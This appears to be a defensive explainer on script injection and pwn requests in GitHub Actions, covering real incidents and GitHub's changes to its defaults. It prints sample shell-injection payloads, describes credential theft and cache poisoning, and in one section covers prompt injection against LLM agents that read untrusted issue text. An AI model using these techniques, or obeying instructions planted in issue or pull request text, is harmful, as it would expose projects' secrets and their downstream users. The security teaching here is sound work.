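# Script injection in GitHub Actions and its lessons for workflows that feed untrusted text to language models

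## How does text from strangers reach an automated workflow?

GitHub is a website where software projects keep their code and discuss it. Projects use its automation service, GitHub Actions, to compile code, test proposed changes, publish new versions and sort bug reports. Much of this work starts when someone outside the project does something on the site, and some of it reads what that person wrote. Script injection is a security flaw in which such text ends up inside a script and the machine runs part of it as a command. Security researchers have described cases in GitHub Actions since about 2020. Projects have since begun to pass the same text to language models, which introduces a related flaw because a model can treat a stranger's text as an instruction. Both flaws depend on how GitHub Actions carries text from the public into a project's automation.

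### From a new issue to a running job

GitHub stores a project's files in a repository. If the repository is public, anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue in it without approval from the project. An issue is a post with a title and a body, typically a bug report or feature request.

Suppose a project's maintainers want every new issue to carry a label such as "bug" or "documentation". GitHub's introduction to GitHub Actions uses labelling new issues as an example. A maintainer writes a workflow, which is a file in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder that names an event and lists the jobs to run when it occurs. The event here is `issues`, with the activity type `opened`.

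When a stranger submits an issue, GitHub looks for workflows that respond to that event. For this event, it uses only workflow files on the default branch, the project's main line of code. Outsiders cannot change that branch, so the stranger can trigger the workflow but not edit it. GitHub then runs the workflow's jobs in parallel, unless one depends on another. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, usually a new virtual machine supplied by GitHub, though a project can also connect its own machines. The job's steps normally run in order. Each step either runs a shell script (a list of commands for the operating system) or calls an action, a reusable piece of code for a common task. All the steps in a job share one runner, so a later step can use whatever an earlier one left there.

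To choose a label, the workflow needs the text of the issue. GitHub supplies it in a bundle of data about the event, and the workflow's author uses expressions to pick values from that bundle. An expression is a placeholder such as `${{ github.event.issue.title }}`, which GitHub replaces with the actual title before the step runs. GitHub assigns some of the values, such as the issue's number, but the stranger writes the title and body.

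Other events bring in other fields that outsiders can write. GitHub's *Script injections*, a page of its security documentation, tells workflow authors to distrust values whose names typically end in `body`, `default_branch`, `email`, `head_ref`, `label`, `message`, `name`, `page_name`, `ref` or `title`. Some of these, such as `head_ref`, do not look like places for free text. `head_ref` is the name of the branch that holds a proposed change, and the person proposing the change picks it. Branch names and email addresses allow more punctuation than most people expect, which matters when a workflow pastes one into a script.

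### What a job can reach

These flaws are serious because jobs often hold credentials. An attacker would gain little from running a command on a temporary machine that held only a copy of public code.

At the start of each job, GitHub automatically creates a GITHUB_TOKEN, a temporary key that lets the job act only on the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes, and on GitHub's own runners it lasts at most six hours. The workflow's author can set the token's permissions with a `permissions` entry in the workflow file, either for the whole workflow or for a single job, and GitHub recommends setting them for each job. The labelling job, for example, needs permission to change issues but not code. If the author sets no permissions, the default applies. According to SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, that default became read-only in 2023.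 SonarSource advises extra care with repositories and organisations that predate the change.

Maintainers add the other credentials themselves. A secret is a value that a project stores with GitHub for its workflows to use, such as the password for the site where it publishes releases. An organisation can share one secret among many repositories. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if its file names that secret, and a project can require a person to approve a job before it receives certain secrets. GitHub blanks out secrets in job logs but does not guarantee that it will catch them all, because a program can print a secret in an altered form that the filter does not recognise.

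The token and the secrets give a job most of its authority to act on the project's behalf. The event that started the job largely determines how much of that authority the job has when it handles a stranger's text.

### Forks, pull requests and four triggers

Outsiders cannot change a project's code directly. They first create a fork, which is a copy of the repository under their own account. They then edit the fork and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge the edits into the original. Maintainers want to test a proposed change before they read it closely, so many projects run workflows on each pull request as it arrives.

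GitHub offers two triggers for this, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains the difference. Under `pull_request`, GitHub makes a trial merge of the proposed change with the project's code and takes everything from the result, including the workflow file, so an outsider can rewrite the workflow that is about to run. To compensate, GitHub gives jobs for pull requests from forks a read-only token and no other secrets. A maintainer may also have to approve the run if the contributor is new to the project. A repository administrator can relax the limit on the token, but only by deliberately changing the settings.

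Under `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch. Because an outsider who opens a pull request cannot change that file, GitHub lets the job have secrets and a token with write access. The trigger is meant for tasks that don't require running the proposed code, such as labelling a pull request or commenting on it. Some workflows fetch and run that code anyway, which gives it access to the project's credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

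The `issues` trigger gets less attention. GitHub lists three events that get only a read-only token and no secrets when they come from a fork: `pull_request` and two pull request review events. The list does not include `issues` or `issue_comment`, which fires when anyone comments on an issue or pull request. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026), a guide from the Python Software Foundation, warns that `issue_comment` carries the same risk as `pull_request_target` because the job runs with the repository's token and secrets.

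The fourth trigger, `workflow_run`, starts one workflow when another starts or finishes. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* notes that the second workflow can have secrets and a token with write access even if the first had neither. Projects use this trigger to have one workflow test the outsider's code without credentials and save the results as a file, and a second workflow, with credentials, read the file and post a comment. The file may still contain whatever the outsider's code put there, so GitHub tells authors to treat it as untrusted data.

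| Trigger | What starts the workflow | Source of the workflow file | GITHUB_TOKEN | Other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | Someone opens or updates a pull request | Trial merge, including the outsider's edits | Read-only | None |
| `pull_request_target` | Someone opens or updates a pull request | Default branch | Can have write access | Available |
| `issues` | Someone opens or changes an issue | Default branch | Can have write access | Available |
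| `workflow_run` | Another workflow starts or finishes | Default branch | Can have write access | Available |

GitHub considers it safe to give a `pull_request_target` workflow credentials because the workflow comes from the default branch and, unless its author arranges otherwise, runs only the project's own code. That reasoning doesn't cover text. The event includes the pull request's title, description and branch name even if the job never touches the proposed code. Issue events likewise include the body of the issue.

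In November 2026, GitHub announced that from December 2 it would block the `pull_request_target` trigger in public repositories unless a project's policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). The rule does not cover the `issues` or `issue_comment` triggers.

### Language models in the same workflows

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in response. In an ordinary chat the user types the prompt, but in an automated workflow the workflow file assembles it, usually from a maintainer's instructions and material from the repository, such as an issue, a proposed change, or the log of a failed test.

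In the simplest use, the model receives an issue and returns only text, such as a summary or the name of a label. In an agent, the software around the model also gives it tools to read and edit files, run shell commands, or post comments and apply labels through GitHub. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there, often through many rounds. Unlike a conventional script, an agent has no list of commands fixed in advance.

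*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects use agents to sort issues, review pull requests, change code, find out why tests fail and help with releases. It gives a simplified version of a workflow that does the labelling chore described above, taken from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When someone opens an issue, a first job puts its title and body into a prompt, together with the maintainers' instructions, and asks Codex to choose labels. A second job takes the answer and applies the labels with an ordinary script. The stranger's words therefore reach the model directly, and can reach the script through the model's answer.

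Prompt injection is a flaw in which a model follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to process. The prompt in the labelling job contains the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's issue, both in plain language. Software can mark where the issue begins and ends, but the model still has to interpret all of it, and a sentence in the issue phrased as an instruction may affect what the model does next. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran such attacks on live workflows in test repositories, describes a boundary between trusted instructions from the workflow's operator and untrusted content from outside. An injection succeeds when the agent acts on untrusted content as if it were a trusted instruction. The study reports that the most advanced models increasingly resist instructions planted in the body of a pull request or issue, but that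 other routes work better.

An agent may inherit the job's authority, including access to files on the runner, the token's permissions and any outside credentials that the workflow supplies. Workflows often need a key to use a commercial model, and projects store that key as a secret. The `pull_request` trigger withholds secrets from forks, so a maintainer who wants a model to review outsiders' pull requests automatically has a reason to choose a trigger with more authority. Isbarov and colleagues had to do this to test Google's workflow on pull requests from forks, changing its trigger from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target`.

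### How widely projects have adopted them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made action that runs their agent inside a workflow. Isbarov and colleagues report that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts don't show how many of the workflows still run, or how many let an outsider start the agent.

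In a May 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues covered more kinds of action and collected the workflow files themselves. They began with 1,035 actions that appeared to use AI and found 13,392 workflows that call them, in 10,792 repositories. Of the 1,033 actions they could analyse, 160 ran agents, 572 used a language model in a more limited way, typically to return text, and 301 did not use a language model.

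GitHub now has its own product for this purpose, GitHub Agentic Workflows. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub made it generally available on 28 October 2026, including on the free plan. A maintainer describes a task in plain English, and the tool turns the description into an ordinary workflow file that runs a coding agent. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the agent can only read by default, and separate jobs make any changes. These protections do not cover workflows in which a maintainer grants write permission directly or adds custom jobs.

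An issue labeller written as a script in 2020 and one built on a language model in 2026 can have the same trigger, the same token and the same stranger's text as input. In both, a program acts on that text with the project's authority. Maintainers have had years to learn which precautions protect scripts. Which of those precautions still work when a language model reads the text?

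## How can an issue title become a shell command?

In a conventional workflow, the trouble starts when an expression sits inside a script. GitHub shows this in its documentation with a step that checks whether the title of a pull request begins with "octocat", the name of the company's mascot:

```yaml
- name: Check PR title
  run: |
    title="${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

Everything under `run` is a shell script. Its first line stores the title in a variable. The lines omitted here compare that variable with a pattern, print a message and report success or failure. The script looks reasonable because the title is in quotation marks, and programmers are used to thinking of quoted text as plain data.

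GitHub fills in the title before the shell starts. It treats the step as a template, replaces the expression with the actual title and saves the result on the runner as a temporary script, which the shell then reads. If the title is an ordinary phrase, the first line stores that phrase and the check works.

GitHub's sample attack uses the title `a"; ls $GITHUB_WORKSPACE"`. The command `ls` lists the files in a folder, and `$GITHUB_WORKSPACE` is the folder where the job keeps its copy of the repository. After the substitution, the first line of the script reads:

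```
title="a"; ls $GITHUB_WORKSPACE""
```

The outsider's quotation mark after the letter "a" closes the string that the maintainer opened. The semicolon ends that command, so the shell runs the next one, `ls`. The outsider's last quotation mark pairs with the maintainer's closing one, so the line is still valid. In GitHub's example, the job log then shows the names of three files.

Once GitHub has pasted the title into the script, nothing marks which characters a maintainer wrote and which came from outside, so the shell, working as designed, parses them all as code. This is called expression injection, and it is closely related to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database query.

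Banning quotation marks in titles would not prevent the injection, because the shell also runs commands written inside double quotes in other notations, such as `$(...)`. Stricter rules on what a field may contain don't help much either. GitHub forbids spaces and colons in branch names, but *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2* (Lobacevski, 2021), a GitHub Security Lab article, showed that a valid branch name can still carry a command. A valid email address can also carry one.

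### A repair that fails and one that works

Putting the title in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts, is the right idea but easy to get wrong. Suppose a maintainer defines a variable called `TITLE` and changes the first line of the script to `title="${{ env.TITLE }}"`. GitHub still replaces the expression `${{ env.TITLE }}` before the shell starts, so the outsider's characters end up at the same place in the script as before. A reviewer may miss this because the new line no longer mentions the pull request.

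The repair that Lobacevski recommends uses the shell's own notation for a variable. Applied to GitHub's example, it changes the top of the step and leaves the remaining lines as they were:

```yaml
- name: Check PR title
  env:
    TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
  run: |
    title="$TITLE"
```

The original expression is now outside the script. GitHub evaluates it and passes the title to the shell as the value of `TITLE`. The script that GitHub saves on the runner contains `$TITLE` in place of the title, whatever the outsider wrote. The shell parses the script into commands before it looks up the variable's value, so a quotation mark or semicolon in the title can't change those commands and is compared with the pattern like any other character.

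Lobacevski also advises putting double quotes around shell variables. Without them, the shell may split a value at its spaces and treat the pieces as separate arguments. This is good practice in shell scripts generally.

The repair keeps the title out of only one script, when the shell parses that script. The flaw can return if a later command builds a second script from the variable, or passes the variable's value to a program that looks for commands in its input. Lobacevski notes that passing the title to an action as an input is not open to injection in the way an inline script is, because GitHub does not generate a script from the value. Whether this is safe still depends on what the action does with the value.

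### What an injected command can reach

How much an attacker gains depends on the trigger. If the title check runs under `pull_request`, an outsider working from a fork gains almost nothing, and could have run commands in that job anyway by changing the project's test code. The same script is far more dangerous in a workflow that responds to new issues, because that job may have access to real credentials.

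Lobacevski describes where those credentials are stored. Workflows often pass them to a step as environment variables, which any command in that step can read. If a maintainer uses an expression to insert a secret into a script, the secret ends up in the temporary script on the runner's disk. Some actions leave credentials in files for later steps. At the time of the article, GitHub's standard action for fetching a repository's code left the repository token in a file unless the workflow disabled this.

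Even a workflow that avoids all of this has the GITHUB_TOKEN in the runner's memory, whether or not the workflow file mentions it. Leaving the token unused therefore doesn't protect it, so a maintainer has to cut its permissions. The token's short life offers limited protection, because an attacker can have a server ready to use it within a fraction of a second. Lobacevski published a demonstration server that used such a token to overwrite a file in a repository.

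### When the runner took orders from the log

A few months before Lobacevski's article, Felix Wilhelm found that a job could be vulnerable if it only printed untrusted text, without putting it in a script. Wilhelm, of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, reported this to GitHub on 21 July 2020.

In 2020, the steps of a job passed information to the runner by printing specially formatted lines, called workflow commands, to standard output, the text that ends up in the log. The `set-env` command set an environment variable for later steps, and `add-path` added a folder to the list of places where later steps look for programs. The runner checked every printed line for such commands. If an action printed the body of an issue, perhaps for debugging, and one line of the body had the right format, the runner carried out the command. According to PortSwigger's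 *Security flaw could allow attackers to write access to repositories*, Wilhelm concluded that "every GitHub action that prints untrusted content" was vulnerable.

Many programs decide what to load or run by looking at their environment, so setting a variable can change what they execute. Wilhelm thought that being able to overwrite ordinary variables used by later steps was probably enough to exploit most complex actions. The fix for expression injection did not prevent this, because a step that read the title safely from `$TITLE` could still expose the job by printing it.

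Wilhelm argued against fixing the affected actions one at a time. He wrote that in some programming languages it is nearly impossible to guarantee that malicious text never reaches standard output. He suggested moving workflow commands to a separate channel, but admitted that this would break a lot of existing code.

In a notice of 1 October, GitHub (2020) introduced environment files. A step writes to these files to set a variable or add a folder, so the runner no longer has to look for those requests in printed text. The runner began to warn about the two old commands, and GitHub planned to disable them after seeing how widely projects used them. GitHub also explained how programs that had to print untrusted text in the meantime could suspend workflow commands. The program prints a stop command containing a random string, and the runner ignores all commands until the same string appears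 again. The string has to change with each run, because an outsider who could predict it could switch the commands back on.

NIST's *CVE-2020-15228 Detail*, the US government's vulnerability database entry for the flaw, also told developers to update GitHub's library for JavaScript actions, which had been sending its requests through the log. Google made the details public 104 days after the report. Its usual deadline is 90 days, but GitHub had asked for another 14, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses Details of GitHub Actions Vulnerability*.

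Sources differed widely on how serious this flaw was. *Environment Variable Injection in GitHub Actions* (2020), a record in OSV, an open database of software flaws, rates its severity at 3.5 out of 10, which counts as low. The score is based on the assumption that an attacker cannot change any data. PortSwigger's account of Wilhelm's findings, however, describes attackers gaining write access to repositories and reading secrets. The low score is hard to reconcile with a flaw that could let a stranger run code in a later step, at least for jobs whose later steps held credentials.

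### A template inside an action

Lobacevski came to the subject partly through a hacking contest at the Ekoparty security conference in 2020. For the contest, a colleague, Bas Alberts, wrote a deliberately vulnerable action that put the body of an issue into a system command. Contestants broke into it by opening issues. Lobacevski then began to find real actions with similar mistakes.

One of them was gajira-comment, an Atlassian action that copies comments on GitHub issues to the matching tickets in Jira, the company's issue tracker. The action had its own placeholders, written in double curly braces without GitHub's dollar sign, and filled them in using the JavaScript library lodash. This was safe as long as the workflow's author wrote the whole template. But the action's documentation mistakenly recommended GitHub's expressions instead.

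When the template contained an expression, replacement happened in two rounds. GitHub first put the text of the comment into the template. The action then used lodash to search the result for its own placeholders. An ordinary comment contained none, so everything worked and the mistake went unnoticed. But if a comment contained a sum in double curly braces, lodash calculated it. Lodash templates could also run any other JavaScript code on the runner.

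In this case, the workflow passed the comment to an action as an input, which is normally safer than pasting it into a shell script, but the action treated the comment as code. To be sure that a workflow is safe, a maintainer therefore also has to know what the actions it calls do with their inputs, and other people wrote most of those actions.

### Searching for the flaw, and counting it

Along with the article, GitHub Security Lab published queries for CodeQL, GitHub's tool for searching code for security flaws. Lobacevski described the script injection query as quite precise, but it did not follow data from one step to another. If one step saves an issue's title as an output and a later step inserts that output into a script, the script refers only to the earlier step's output, so a search for `github.event.issue.title` inside scripts would miss the injection. The query also depended on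 CodeQL's JavaScript support, so it worked only on repositories with at least one JavaScript file.

Catching the two-step case requires taint tracking. An analysis tool marks a value as untrusted where it enters the program, follows it through every assignment and hand-off, and raises an alert if it reaches code that will execute it.

*ARGUS* (Muralee, Koishybayev and colleagues, 2023) applied this technique to GitHub Actions on a large scale, using a tool that analyses workflows and the actions they call without running either. The tool has to trace values across both, because an issue title may enter in a workflow file and become dangerous only inside an action. Some actions are JavaScript programs, and others, called composite actions, are bundles of steps much like a workflow. The tool also estimates what an attacker could do with each flaw it finds, such as gaining access to the repository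 or stealing its secrets.

The team ran ARGUS on 2,778,483 workflows, which referred to 31,725 actions, and found critical code injection flaws in 4,307 of the workflows (about one in 650) and 80 of the actions. The researchers call such flaws pervasive, which fits the absolute number better than the rate. But many workflows never handle text from outsiders, so the rate among those that do must be higher. A flawed action can also expose every workflow that passes untrusted text to it, so the count of 80 understates their importance.

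ARGUS found flaws at more than seven times the rate of the earlier tools that Muralee and colleagues compared it with, and they conclude that taint tracking is necessary to detect this kind of flaw. False alerts do not seem to explain the difference. The figures for actions in the team's poster on *ARGUS* (2024) add up to 320 correct alerts and 15 false ones, so about 95% of the alerts were right.

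GitHub later added taint tracking to CodeQL's support for workflows. In a post about the new version, GitHub said the old query could identify only "simplistic code injections" and handled workflow syntax incompletely. It also said people were confused by having to turn on JavaScript scanning in projects without any JavaScript.

Better scanners have not eliminated script injection. In 2026 Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a company that sells monitoring software, reported that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow vulnerable to script injection or to problems with dangerous triggers such as `pull_request_target`. The figure combines two kinds of problem and includes any organisation with a single vulnerable workflow, even if it has hundreds of others, so it does not show that script injection has spread since 2023.

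### The campaign of September 2026

Attackers still look for this flaw. An advisory from 1 March 2026 on the site of Openwall (2026), a security project, describes hackerbot-claw, an automated campaign that scanned public repositories for insecure workflows. The weaknesses it looked for included unsafe input in inline scripts. Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted.

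Six months later, someone attacked a much larger group of projects with almost no effort per project. Radware, a security company, found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, most of them posted within 43 minutes on 1 September. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, gives the details from a report in The Register, a technology news site. The targets included the security scanner Trivy, the package manager Homebrew and the repository for GitHub's documentation.

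Each post contained a shell command inside an HTML comment, which browsers do not display, so a maintainer reading the issue would have seen nothing unusual. GitHub, however, passes the raw text to workflows, including the hidden parts. The command could run only if a workflow inserted that text directly into a shell script, which is the mistake in GitHub's title check. If it ran, it collected the job's environment variables and tried to send them to a server the attacker controlled.

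The posts came from 74 GitHub accounts, but Radware's researchers suspect that one person ran the campaign. Many of the accounts had a history of real development work, so the researchers think the attacker had probably taken them over. A project that trusts accounts with an established record could therefore still be vulnerable.

Radware examined logs from the workflows that the posts had triggered and found evidence in two cases that the command had run. It could not determine whether the attacker gained write access, changed any code or reached users of the affected projects. Two cases out of 83 posts is a far lower rate than Datadog Security Labs reports for hackerbot-claw, possibly because hackerbot-claw looked for vulnerable workflows before attacking. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because hackerbot-claw also exploited weaknesses other than script injection.

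But a low yield may be enough for the attacker. Opening an issue is free, and the workflow starts within about a second, before a maintainer is likely to see the post. One token with write access to a popular project could let an attacker reach everyone who installs that project's software. Radware's researcher Gabi Nakibly guessed that this was the aim.

Radware told all the maintainers. Most of the repositories have since been fixed, though the researchers could not confirm that all of them had. They advise projects to treat outside text as untrusted, to give workflows as few permissions and secrets as possible, and to keep workflows that outsiders can trigger separate from jobs with more permissions. The last two measures limit the damage even when someone has overlooked an unsafe expression.

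The researchers came across the campaign while searching GitHub issues and comments for prompt injection aimed at language models. These 83 posts instead targeted the shell.

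## What is a pwn request, and why has the flaw lasted?

Expression injection inserts a command into a script that the maintainers wrote. A pwn request is more direct, because a pull request can contain whole programs. A workflow that holds the project's credentials runs those programs by design, so the attacker doesn't need to find a script that mishandles a title.

### Why GitHub created the privileged trigger

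Until August 2020, GitHub ran every workflow for a pull request from a public fork with a read-only token and no secrets. This protected public repositories, but a workflow could not easily label an outsider's pull request or reply to it. GitHub (2020) introduced `pull_request_target` to solve that problem, and `workflow_run` on the same day.

GitHub's standard checkout action copies a repository's code onto the runner. Under `pull_request_target`, it fetches the project's own code unless the workflow's author specifies something else. In the first article of the series that includes Lobacevski's, GitHub Security Lab described projects that had switched their test workflows to the new trigger without changing the checkout step. These workflows were not vulnerable, but they were useless for testing contributions because they tested the project's existing code instead of the proposed change.

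A maintainer who notices this can make the tests work by adding a line that points the checkout action at the contributor's version. The next step builds or tests that version with the project's credentials. Fiedler and Larson say the maintainers whose projects they have seen attacked were not careless, because "the unsafe version is one line away from the safe one".

### How fetched files come to run

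A workflow can copy a contributor's files onto a runner and search them, or compare them with the project's own, without running any code in them. GitHub Security Lab considers this safe as long as the workflow treats the files as passive data.

A workflow can easily run the contributor's files by accident, though, because many ordinary commands take their instructions from files in the current folder. A build command reads a build script, which the contributor may have rewritten. A test command runs whatever tests it finds, including any the contributor added. Even installing dependencies (the packages a project relies on) can run code. In npm, the standard package system for JavaScript, a package can include scripts that run automatically during installation, so an attacker's code may run before the build starts.

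GitHub adds configuration files to the list and warns that execution "does not require an obvious build step". A maintainer who reads the workflow file may see only a familiar command, with no mention of the file that controls it. Coding agents add another kind of controlling file, the instruction file that an agent loads from its working folder.

### Splitting the work between two workflows

Many projects only need to test a contribution, and GitHub Security Lab recommends that they go back to `pull_request`. Others need to run the contributor's code and then do something that requires write access, such as posting the test results as a comment. The Lab proposes that these projects split the work between two workflows.

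An unprivileged workflow starts on `pull_request`. It builds and tests the contributor's code with a read-only token and no secrets, then saves the results as an artifact (a file that GitHub keeps after the job ends). When that run ends, `workflow_run` triggers a privileged workflow, which downloads the artifact and posts the comment but never runs the contributor's code.

In the article's example, the artifact holds only the pull request's number. The privileged workflow checks that the earlier run was for a pull request and succeeded. It then reads the number and posts a thank-you note on that pull request.

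The remedy works only if the privileged workflow handles artifacts carefully, because those made from untrusted pull requests "are themselves untrusted". The contributor can edit both the unprivileged workflow and the code it runs, and so controls what goes into the file. In the example, the privileged workflow therefore converts the saved value to a number before using it. GitHub Security Lab considers it safe to read a number this way or to post the text of a test report, but running a program that the unprivileged workflow had built would bring the original flaw back. The conversion checks only the form of the value, so a contributor could still supply the number of somebody else's pull request, though this hardly matters when the number is used to post a thank-you note.

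Some projects adopted the split but overlooked the condition. GitHub Security Lab ran new CodeQL queries on a wide range of open-source projects and, as the fourth article of the series reports, found many privileged workflows that used artifacts without checking their contents. The article advises unpacking artifacts in a temporary folder, where they can't overwrite the project's files, and checking that a value meant to be a number is one. A contributor can also change what triggers the unprivileged workflow by editing its file in a pull request. Some maintainers overlooked this and believed that outsiders couldn't start their privileged workflow, because it followed a workflow that ran only on new releases. Other projects, including Cloudflare's Workers SDK, relied on a check that the privileged workflow was running in the project's own repository, which always passed because a `workflow_run`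 job always runs there.

The opening article also described a quicker fix, in which the workflow runs only after someone with write access has reviewed the pull request and given it a label such as "safe to test". GitHub Security Lab recommended this only as a stopgap, because reviewers make mistakes and the contributor may add new code after the review but before the job starts. The later article recommends fetching the reviewed commit by its identifier, instead of the latest state of the branch, so that the workflow doesn't use code added after the review.

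### Ultralytics, December 2024

In December 2024, Ultralytics' Python library for recognising objects in images had almost 60 million downloads. On 4 December, version 8.3.41 appeared on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, this version contained code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses a victim's computer to earn money for someone else. The next version, 8.3.42, had the same problem.

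Snyk, another security company, traced the break-in to two pull requests and a workflow that tidied the project's code. The workflow ran under `pull_request_target` and used an expression to insert the contributor's branch name into a script. Expression injection let the attacker run a command, and the trigger gave the job running that command privileges. ReversingLabs says the injection was already known and had been reported before.

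The malicious code reached the release through the cache. GitHub lets jobs keep files between runs so they don't have to download or rebuild everything each time. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the attacker had tampered with the cache used to build the project's releases. The project's normal publishing workflow then built and uploaded the altered package. Socket, citing the project's advisory, reports that the mining software was in the published files but not in the public repository, so reading the source code would not have revealed it.

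Cutting the token's permissions does not stop this kind of attack. GitHub Security Lab points out that a `pull_request_target` job with every permission removed could still poison the cache and, through it, reach more privileged workflows. GitHub has since made the default branch's cache read-only for these jobs, unless a workflow's author opts out.

The attacker then published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, using a PyPI API token (a type of password) that was still available to the project's workflow. The project had already moved to Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases from a named workflow that proves its identity with a short-lived credential. Nobody had revoked the token, which PyPI thinks may have been left over from before the move.

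The project's founder, Glenn Jocher, wrote that the attack seemed to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing, which records the workflow that published a package. According to Socket, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, the company that helped build the system, disagreed because the signed records for the compromised packages were valid. Woodruff's argument is stronger, since the project's own workflow had published the first two packages, and a record of origin can't show that the build was clean. The records did help investigators rule out a stolen PyPI token for the first two versions, and the absence of records for the last two suggested that a stolen token was used for those.

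PyPI's administrators removed all four versions. TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports that Ultralytics stopped automatic releases. PyPI advised other projects to avoid `pull_request_target` and shared caches in their release process. It also planned changes to help projects find tokens they no longer used.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, and these versions stayed available for four hours. When someone installed one, a script searched the computer for sensitive data, tried to use any AI tools it found, such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository.

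In *S1ngularity*, the project's post-mortem, Strumpflohner blames three conditions that coincided. The project's workflow for checking pull request titles had the same flaw as GitHub's documentation example, but ran under `pull_request_target`. The repository still had GitHub's original setting, which gave every workflow's token write access. Finally, the workflow that published releases could be started on request by a person or a program. An injected command in the title check could therefore use that job's token to make the publishing workflow, which held the project's npm token, run an altered script.

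The Nx team had misjudged the danger. In the project's advisory, reproduced by OSV, the team says it understood the injection once someone reported it but didn't see how it could expose any secrets, because the title check had none. That workflow alone couldn't expose any, but an attacker with a token that can write to a repository can often reach the secrets of its other workflows.

Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) classes the Nx attack as a pwn request. According to the Nx project, though, the attack began with the text of a pull request title, and the workflow that checked the title did not need to fetch the contributor's code. A project that looked only for unsafe checkouts would have missed the flaw.

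The team's first repair corrected the workflow on the default branch, but GitHub Security Lab reported that Lobacevski found the vulnerable version still in two other branches. At that time, GitHub took a `pull_request_target` workflow from whichever branch the contributor asked to change, so an outsider could still run the vulnerable version by choosing one of those two. By then, publishing an Nx package required a second proof of identity, which would have limited the damage.

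That requirement was one of the more important repairs Strumpflohner lists. The project also replaced its stored npm token with npm's version of Trusted Publishing, which leaves no long-lived token to steal. That alone might not have been enough, since an attacker who controls the publishing workflow may be able to publish through it. A person now has to approve each release.

Nx also began to require approval before running workflows for any outside contributor. This would not have stopped the original attack, because `pull_request_target` workflows skip the approval step, according to GitHub Security Lab. The project noticed the attack because the malicious packages lacked signed records of origin, but npm had still let people install them.

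### Attacks that spread to other projects

A flaw in one project's workflow can expose other projects that use its software. Fiedler and Larson describe a case from March 2026 that began when an attacker exploited a `pull_request_target` workflow in Trivy, a security scanner. About three weeks later, someone released a malicious version of Trivy. An API token leaked through that version, and malicious releases of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, appeared on PyPI. Both projects have since moved to Trusted Publishing.

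Google reports that a criminal group it calls UNC6780 has made money by selling stolen credentials or sharing them with ransomware and extortion gangs. One way the group got into software projects was through `pull_request_target`.

### How GitHub changed its defaults

GitHub's first changes gave maintainers more control but did little about pwn requests. In April 2021, GitHub (2021) let projects restrict the GITHUB_TOKEN's permissions but kept read and write access as the default. Two days later, GitHub (2021) began to require a maintainer's approval before workflows ran on a first-time contributor's pull request, to stop people from using pull requests to mine cryptocurrency on GitHub's machines. This protects a project's computing time, but the approval requirement doesn't apply to workflows triggered by `pull_request_target`, which have access to credentials.

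In February 2023, GitHub made read-only tokens the default, but only for new organisations and new repositories in personal accounts (GitHub, 2023). Existing ones kept their settings. A new repository in an organisation inherits the organisation's setting, so one created today can start with the permissive default of an organisation set up years ago. Four months later, GitHub (2023) said that default settings still gave a significant number of workflows full write access they did not need. It released a tool that monitors a workflow run and recommends the minimum permissions.

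The problem of old branches lasted until the end of 2025. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from 8 December the `pull_request_target` trigger would always use the workflow file on the default branch, so one correction there is now enough. It acknowledged that attackers had exploited outdated workflows in other branches after maintainers thought they had fixed the flaw. Unlike the change to the token's default, this one applied to projects automatically.

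In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed the checkout action so that version 7 does not fetch code from a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` workflow, or in a `workflow_run` workflow that a pull request triggered. A maintainer can override this by adding the option `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it. GitHub also planned to add the protection to older supported versions on 16 July, and TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* confirms that it did.

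Workflows that name an exact version of the checkout action did not receive the new protection automatically. Security guides, including PyPI's, recommend naming exact versions so that nobody can change an action without the project's knowledge. Some careful projects will therefore have to update the checkout action themselves.

The checkout action's refusal also doesn't stop a script from downloading the code with other tools, and it doesn't apply to other triggers, such as `issue_comment`. It has no effect on expression injection, which requires no checkout. Fiedler and Larson describe an attack from April 2026 that combined a comment trigger with expression injection. The Python project elementary-data had a workflow that started on comments and inserted their text directly into a shell script. One crafted comment gave the attacker a token with write access. The attacker used it to add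 a malicious file and mark a new release, which the project's release workflow then published to PyPI.

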